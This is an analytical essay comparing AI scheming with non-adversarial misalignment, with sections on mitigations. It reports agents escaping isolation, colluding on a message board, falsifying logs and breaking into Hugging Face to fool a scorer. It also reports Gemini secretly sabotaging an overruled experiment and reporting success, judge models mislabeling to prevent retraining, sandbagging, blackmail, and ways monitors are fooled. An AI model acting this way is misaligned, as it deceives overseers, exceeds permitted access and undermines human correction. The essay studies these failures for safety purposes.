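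However, Dubiński and colleagues found that such fixes can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in a format resembling its code training. In another experiment, they inoculated GPT-4.1 by calling it "a malicious, evil assistant" while training it to write insecure code. It later gave misaligned answers even when the instructions called it direct and honest.

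Inoculation left less of this hidden misalignment when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's production training probably does both, so the problem may be smaller there than in these experiments.

Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow fault can lead to openly malicious behavior, but it isn't scheming. A schemer would be unlikely to reveal itself by recommending bank robbery to anyone who asked for money advice. The conditional version looks more like scheming, because the model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves elsewhere. But it misbehaves when prompts resemble its training data, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it has worked out when it is safe to misbehave.

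### Fitness-seeking

A model could also become adversarial without turning malicious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seeking" for motives to do well in training and evaluation. One fitness-seeker might pursue high reward on its current task, like Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seeker. Another might try to become the model that the company deploys. Mallen argues that current models' cheating increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, although it is still somewhat incoherent.

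He thinks fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in three respects:

- They want little. A company can give a model a high score at almost no cost, whereas a schemer may want control of the future.
- They are selfish. A copy that cares only about its own score would report another copy's misbehaviour if this earned a reward.
- They are easier to notice. A model that cares only about the current task can't wait years for a better opportunity, so it cheats now, while people can still correct it.

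These are weakest for a model that wants to be deployed, because it has a reason to hide its own faults and those of its copies.

Even so, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluator METR, argues that a capable enough reward-seeker would take over, because controlling its own reward would be more reliable than leaving people in control of it. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about apparent-success-seeking. An agent that wants its work to look good could eventually take control of whoever judges it, as the systems in Christiano's second story do.

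The danger from a reward-seeking model depends on its capability. Suppose a model values a perfect score at 1, which a successful takeover would secure, and a failed takeover at 0. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that people will unfairly mark it down to 0, cooperating is worth 0.98 to it, so it would attempt a takeover only if it put the chance of success above 98%. A schemer that expects people to allow it a tenth of what it wants would try at any chance above 10%. The reward-seeker is much safer while takeovers are likely to fail. If the company could guarantee its score 99.9% of the time, the threshold would rise to 99.9%, but a vastly superhuman model might be that confident of success.

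Mallen shares some of the scepticism about this argument. A model with only a few actions left in its task has little chance of taking over the world to improve its score. He also doubts that models capable of taking over would still be fitness-seekers, since competition and reflection might have given them more ambitious goals by then. The calculation assumes that a model considers every way of achieving its goals. A model with a collection of habits that happened to score well might never consider taking over.

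These failures may not stay easy to notice either. If a company repeatedly trains away the cheating it sees, the models that do best may be those that cheat only where nobody looks. The company could unintentionally turn a clumsy reward-seeker into something close to a schemer.

### How a goal could spread between agents

A harmful goal could arise in one running copy of a model and then spread to others. Mallen describes how an agent might acquire an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task. It might also hide a small failure and then need to hide the cover-up too. It could then influence other agents through shared memory files, chat channels or code. His example is xAI's Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as the trait spread through what it and others had posted.

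Spread matters because even a very rare event will happen somewhere among enough agents. If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring such a goal, a company running a million agents should expect one case. If each affected agent then won over half an agent on average, the original agent would end up with about one follower. If each won over two, about 2,000 agents would be affected after ten rounds. The number each agent wins over depends on how the agents communicate and how readily they trust one another.

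Selfish agents could also join in without adopting the goal. An ambitious agent might promise them high scores for helping, which it could easily give them if it later controlled the scoring. Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating didn't test whether a long-term goal spreads in the same way.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 incident is the best real-world evidence on several of these questions. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret, again called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and separate from each other, but many of them got around the restrictions, communicated on a message board of their own and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

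For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

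Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI classifier to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and about 60 as motivated mainly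 by learning about it.

OpenAI wasn't using the stricter scorer that the agents thought might be in place. Its version checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed:

- Reward hacking. Complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and training then reinforced them.
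- Persistence. The agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer.
- Unauthorised communication. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which it had wanted agents to work together.
- Taking on one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

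The agents were also running without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Like Anthropic, it had tested dangerous abilities with its protections off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated but wasn't.

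### Was it scheming?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thought early on that the incident showed no scheming. Later findings largely support him on the agents' motives. The agents were trying to pass a test and very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. One of the message board's main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. An agent that wanted lasting access to other companies' systems would have had good reason to continue.

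More troublingly, the agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the alterations they found were small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but people would read the same records. Many agents also recognised that the attack was not allowed. A scan of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

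The agents were also less selfish than Mallen's account predicts. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One still had a very large budget when others persuaded it to end its run early, and it wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Such agents often thought their own chances were already ruined, so they may have felt they had little to lose. Their training in teamwork may also have contributed. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that copies with separate tasks will refuse to work together against its rules.

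The agents' behavior was easy to notice, but that didn't help much either. A team at OpenAI saw message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant that activity was. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

Cotra's reading of the incident is much more alarming than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. She wrote in August that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. Those agents could then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gain control as the company handed over more of its work. She thinks the July agents could have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators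 instead of a scorer.

Her argument is strongest on what the agents could do. They divided up the work, passed projects on when a run ended, and together achieved things that probably none of them would have managed alone. The argument is weaker on what they wanted, because nothing in the July findings shows agents trying to keep control for its own sake. "Halfway" implies that the remaining steps are about as hard as the earlier ones, but nobody knows how easily a group that wants to pass a test would become one that wants to survive.

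Limits in the investigation also make the absence of scheming less certain. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. They also couldn't question the research model or rerun it from chosen points, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

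The break-in is a borderline case under the definitions used here. Each agent's conduct grew out of its task, which makes it bounded in Barak's sense. But together the agents knowingly worked against OpenAI's controls for days, on a project that nobody had assigned and that outlasted many of them.

### Models that act on motives of their own

The agents at Hugging Face were still trying to pass a test, but in simulations published by Anthropic, models sometimes worked against the people in charge because they disagreed with them. For these simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed models from several companies in invented workplaces and looked for harmful behaviour (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

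In one scenario, a research team planned to change a model in a way that would remove its ability to report on its inner states. The agent running the experiment had objected, and the project leader had overruled it. As that agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it made the experiment do nothing and reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked directly. In eight more runs, it openly intervened without permission. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many of them openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission.

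In a second experiment, models judged whether another AI had followed its instructions. In each transcript, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the judges were told that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they were told that the wrong label would have that effect instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the expected effect on training must have influenced the labels.

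Clearer instructions sharply reduced the errors, as did an explicit option to decline. But with the original instructions and the option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases.

These models had no apparent plan to gain power. They objected to something they encountered and acted on that objection, which some people would find admirable. But Gemini's secret sabotage was adversarial, because the model pursued a hidden aim against the people it worked for. The false labels come closer to scheming in another way, since the judges were trying to protect certain values in future models. Lynch and colleagues point out that an agent might sabotage a training run and a judge that shared its objection might decline to report it.

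The rates are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them against particular models. They also chose the kind of refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models don't show that those models are more honest. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test, a higher count than for any other model.

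This behaviour also became adversarial without reward hacking. Gemini wasn't trying to score well, and the judges could have scored well by following the instructions. Removing every faulty reward might therefore not solve the problem, particularly if developers want models to have strong ethical views.

### Why ordinary failures may stay ordinary

The best reason to expect non-adversarial failures to stay non-adversarial is that most of them end when the task does. Anthropic's research model stopped hacking when it learned that it could quit an impossible exercise without penalty, and the agents at OpenAI misbehaved mostly on problems they couldn't solve. If impossible tasks drive this behaviour, giving models a safe way to stop should prevent much of it. A model with an independent long-term goal would also have reasons to misbehave on easy tasks.

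Newer models also do better on many tests. GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permitted target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't, and Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has made substantial progress on its older blackmail scenarios. These results are hard to reconcile with a steady progression from cheating to hostility. However, some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

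No one has demonstrated a stable, long-term hidden goal in a deployed frontier model, despite increasingly thorough searches. But parts of what scheming would require have appeared in separate cases. Emergent misalignment involved a general change of character, the Hugging Face attack involved large-scale cooperation against the rules, and Gemini's sabotage involved secret action against an employer. No single case has combined all three with a plan to gain power. That is reassuring about current models, but much less so about the next ones, because each of the three has already appeared without anyone intending it.

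Researchers could test the boundary more directly by recreating the Hugging Face conditions in a properly isolated environment, letting the agents organise, and then convincing them that their scores were final. If the agents stopped, their cooperation had probably depended on the test. If they kept recruiting others and protecting their access, the group would have acquired an aim of its own.

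## How the danger compares with scheming, and what helps prevent it

Carlsmith considers schemers the most dangerous kind of model. If he is right, AI companies may need to devote much of their safety effort to scheming, even though nobody has demonstrated it in a deployed frontier model and failures with simpler causes keep damaging real systems. How they should divide that effort depends on how much warning people would get of each danger and whether the same precautions work against both.

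### Why Carlsmith puts scheming first

Carlsmith focuses mainly on a possibly short period when AI systems can't yet take over but could do a lot of useful safety research. Schemers threaten that research because they hide their goals and can wait to act on them.

Suppose a takeover won't be feasible for six months. A model that cares only about its score on a week-long task has no reason to help prepare one, whereas a schemer would start preparing now. The schemer may want power for other AI systems as well as itself, so it might join another system's plot or keep quiet about it. This last point follows from Carlsmith's definition of a schemer, but he says little about how schemers would work together.

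Carlsmith calls such preparation "early undermining". A schemer might leave security holes in a company's code for a later escape, or produce safety research designed to fail in a way that helps a takeover. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In Carlsmith's example, a company wants to know whether a model can hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. Anyone can see whether the banana appears, so the company can reward success without knowing how to do the hack. A reward-seeker will try its best, but a schemer might fail deliberately so that the company underestimates its abilities.

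However, a schemer that sandbags or commits sabotage risks getting caught. People could then study how it came to scheme and use the case to warn others. A cautious schemer might therefore hold back, and until it acted, it would be about as safe to use as a reward-seeker.

### Why ordinary failures could still be the larger danger

Non-adversarial failures are already common. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents faked results and escaped from test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done, so not all of the incidents are clearly non-adversarial. Anthropic (2026) describes another case, in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an agent's code and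 the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that the most dangerous AI is one that "obeys too well", like the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew to complete its mission. The paper's real-world examples include a stock market crash caused by high-speed trading programs and YouTube's promotion of divisive videos. These show that obedient systems can do harm, but not that they do more harm than scheming systems would.

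A better argument concerns how many mild failures people will see before the first severe one. If one failure in 1,000 is severe, they will see an average of 999 milder ones first and can learn from them. If one in four is severe, they will see an average of only three, and there is a 25% chance that the first failure is severe. A company moves towards the second situation when it gives an agent a more critical job, and it may do so because the agent did well in its last one.

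Much of Carlsmith's case depends on ordinary failures being easier to learn from. That advantage shrinks if companies put models into critical roles faster than they learn how those models fail. But scheming could still be worse, because a schemer would choose when and where to fail. Suppose a hospital has three backup systems, each independently out of order one day in ten. An accident on a random day would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening while all three were out of order. A schemer could wait for such a day, which would come about once every three years.

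People can also be satisfied with current models and still worry about scheming. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones.

### Tests, fixes and early warnings

The two threats differ in what people can expect to learn before a disaster.

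| | Non-adversarial failures | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Do tests reveal it? | Often, if testers think of the right situation | Only if the model misjudges when it is safe to act, or its internal activity gives it away |
| When do failures happen? | Throughout use | Possibly all at once, when they are most likely to succeed |
| Does fixing observed cases help? | Often, if the fix reaches the cause instead of teaching the model to cheat unseen | It may teach the model to hide better |
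| Do early incidents give warning? | Yes, if people recognise what they mean | A careless schemer would give a clear warning, a careful one none |

In practice, people have missed warnings of non-adversarial failures too. Anthropic had described milder forms of Mythos 5's faults in earlier system cards. For example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. But Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal that Mythos 5 would attack real systems. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

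OpenAI had a more direct warning in mid-June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when its agents found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They used it to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions (Import AI, 2026). OpenAI found out, and the agents' activity fell sharply a day later, probably because the company intervened. But in July its agents were cooperating on a different message board, so closing the first channel evidently hadn't removed whatever led them to look for one.

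### Can AI systems check one another?

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak proposes that AI systems monitor one another, which assumes that a model and its monitor have no shared agenda. A single monitor might miss something, but a company could add more monitors, give them better instructions, or use its strongest model as the monitor. If models were schemers, the company would have reason to trust weaker ones more, and extra monitors would be useless if all of them were colluding.

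Adding monitors helps less when they make the same mistakes. If each catches half of all harmful actions and their misses are independent, five monitors together will miss about 3% (0.5⁵). Now suppose that in 20% of cases the agent's explanation would convince any monitor. Each monitor could still catch half of all harmful actions, but five together would miss about 21%, even without colluding.

Anthropic's monitor had this kind of weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Similarly, Redwood Research reports that agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to less critical reviews. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to a learned habit of playing down problems. These faults may be correctable, since Anthropic's monitor did much better when it judged the same actions without the model's explanations. That result supports Barak's view that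 better monitoring can catch more failures.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with his argument, because agents with separate tasks cooperated across runs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that some agents gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. It concludes that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone.

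Barak could reply that nobody had asked these agents to monitor one another, and that they were all trying to pass the same test. An agent clearly assigned to report misconduct might have behaved differently. But an assignment isn't always enough. In Anthropic's labelling experiment, Claude models often gave false labels when they opposed what the true ones would be used for. The evidence so far suggests Barak is right that current models share no long-term agenda, but effective monitoring also requires monitors that don't share blind spots and agents that don't pick up one another's goals.

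Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, which could help against both scheming and non-adversarial misalignment.

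### Repairing the rewards

Developers can remove or repair training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic suspects reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to break out of test environments. In a simulation of such tasks, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic believes repaired training tasks contributed to the improvement, though it also changed other parts of training.

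A separate experiment gives better evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to much worse behaviour. Anthropic ran a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack on eight of its released models, and none of them attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. The experiment does not show how much safer a model becomes when developers repair the faulty tasks they happen to find.

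Anthropic's models have also become less prone to biased reasoning. On the company's 10-point scale, most models before Mythos 5 had median scores between 5 and 7, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both scored 1. The improvement is more convincing because Anthropic hadn't been tracking this fault closely before the incidents, so it can't have trained these models to do well on the new test.

### Teaching reasons

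Better rewards won't help in situations that training leaves out. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why older Claude models blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, which didn't teach the models how to behave as agents. When a dilemma resembled the start of a dramatic story, the models fell back on what they had read about AI systems in such stories.

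The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that explained the assistant's values | About 3% |
| Advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

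The advice worked best even though it was least like the test, and it needed far less text than the other methods. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

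Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like those in the blackmail test reduced its blackmail rate to almost zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had this training. A company that trains on its own test may therefore lose a useful warning without making the model much safer.

OpenAI had less success with training documents. In its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI, and the choice made no substantial difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The two companies used different documents and models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends heavily on the details.

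In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that, in Anthropic's experience, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results from May show that training can carry over to very different situations, but Lindsey's remark suggests that developers shouldn't count on it.

AI systems can now search for such fixes themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training methods that improved benchmark scores for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, including sycophancy and deception, without reducing the models' capabilities. This could make repairs much cheaper. But the benchmarks are proxies, and the experience with Sonnet 4.5 shows why a company should also test the repaired models in situations the search didn't use.

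### Limiting what a failure can do

Developers and users can also limit the damage a model does when training fails. The simplest way is to give an agent only the access its task needs. PocketOS would have kept its live data if the token its agent found had only allowed it to manage web domains. A delay before the deletion took effect would also have helped. A person has to check irreversible actions, such as giving a patient a drug, before the agent takes them.

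Software can automatically block some dangerous actions. Anthropic tested a classifier from its coding product on the three main hacking incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that attack closely resembled a normal exercise. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target once blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

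Access limits do little about harmful advice like ChatGPT's, but a staged release can limit how many people a new fault reaches. If OpenAI had given the April update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users for two weeks, 5 million people would have received it, probably enough for someone to notice the flattery. Two weeks is too short, however, to reveal a delusion that develops over several months.

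Barak argues for making advanced models widely available, with strong safeguards and monitoring, instead of keeping them inside companies and security agencies. He says failures are more likely to go unnoticed in closed settings, whereas a public model has millions of people looking at it. The argument is persuasive for faults that users can see, such as flattery, but less so for a hidden flaw in safety research, which few users could recognise.

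### Incident reports, resilience and the law

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but METR suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

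Sharing incidents has already helped, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. OpenAI says it is working on a framework for when and how to share them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasise defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that policymakers can't reliably predict which AI risks will prove serious and so should favour measures that would help in many possible futures. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies could make society more fragile, because many services would depend on the same models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

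Resilience is especially useful against correlated failures. A hospital that can work from paper records for two days will cope better with a failure whether the cause is a bad reward, a scheming model or an ordinary software fault. But resilience only works if people survive the first failure and can still correct the system. It would do little against a nuclear war, or a model that had already taken control of the people meant to correct it.

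The European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to run electricity supplies, to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act exempts military systems, and AI safety research isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not cover two of the most dangerous settings.

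### Where the two threats compete for effort

Many precautions work against both scheming and non-adversarial misalignment. Narrow permissions limit what a schemer or a reckless agent can do, and tools that read a model's internal activity could expose a hidden goal or a false report. Fixing flawed rewards mainly reduces non-adversarial failures, but it may also make cheating less likely to develop into more hostile behaviour.

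Scheming and non-adversarial misalignment sometimes call for different choices. A company worried about biased reasoning might use its most capable model as a monitor, whereas one worried about scheming might prefer a weaker model that it trusts more. Training on every observed failure usually makes sense for ordinary faults, but a company looking for schemers would want to keep some tests out of training and study a suspicious model before changing it. Publishing detailed accounts of tests helps other developers, but future models may read them too, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

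Work on ordinary failures and work on scheming compete for people most directly inside AI companies, where the same few researchers may have to choose between fixing training tasks and looking for hidden goals. Much of the other work on ordinary failures is done by people who would not have studied scheming anyway, such as the engineers who maintain a hospital's backups. Governments could therefore do much more about ordinary failures without taking researchers away from scheming.
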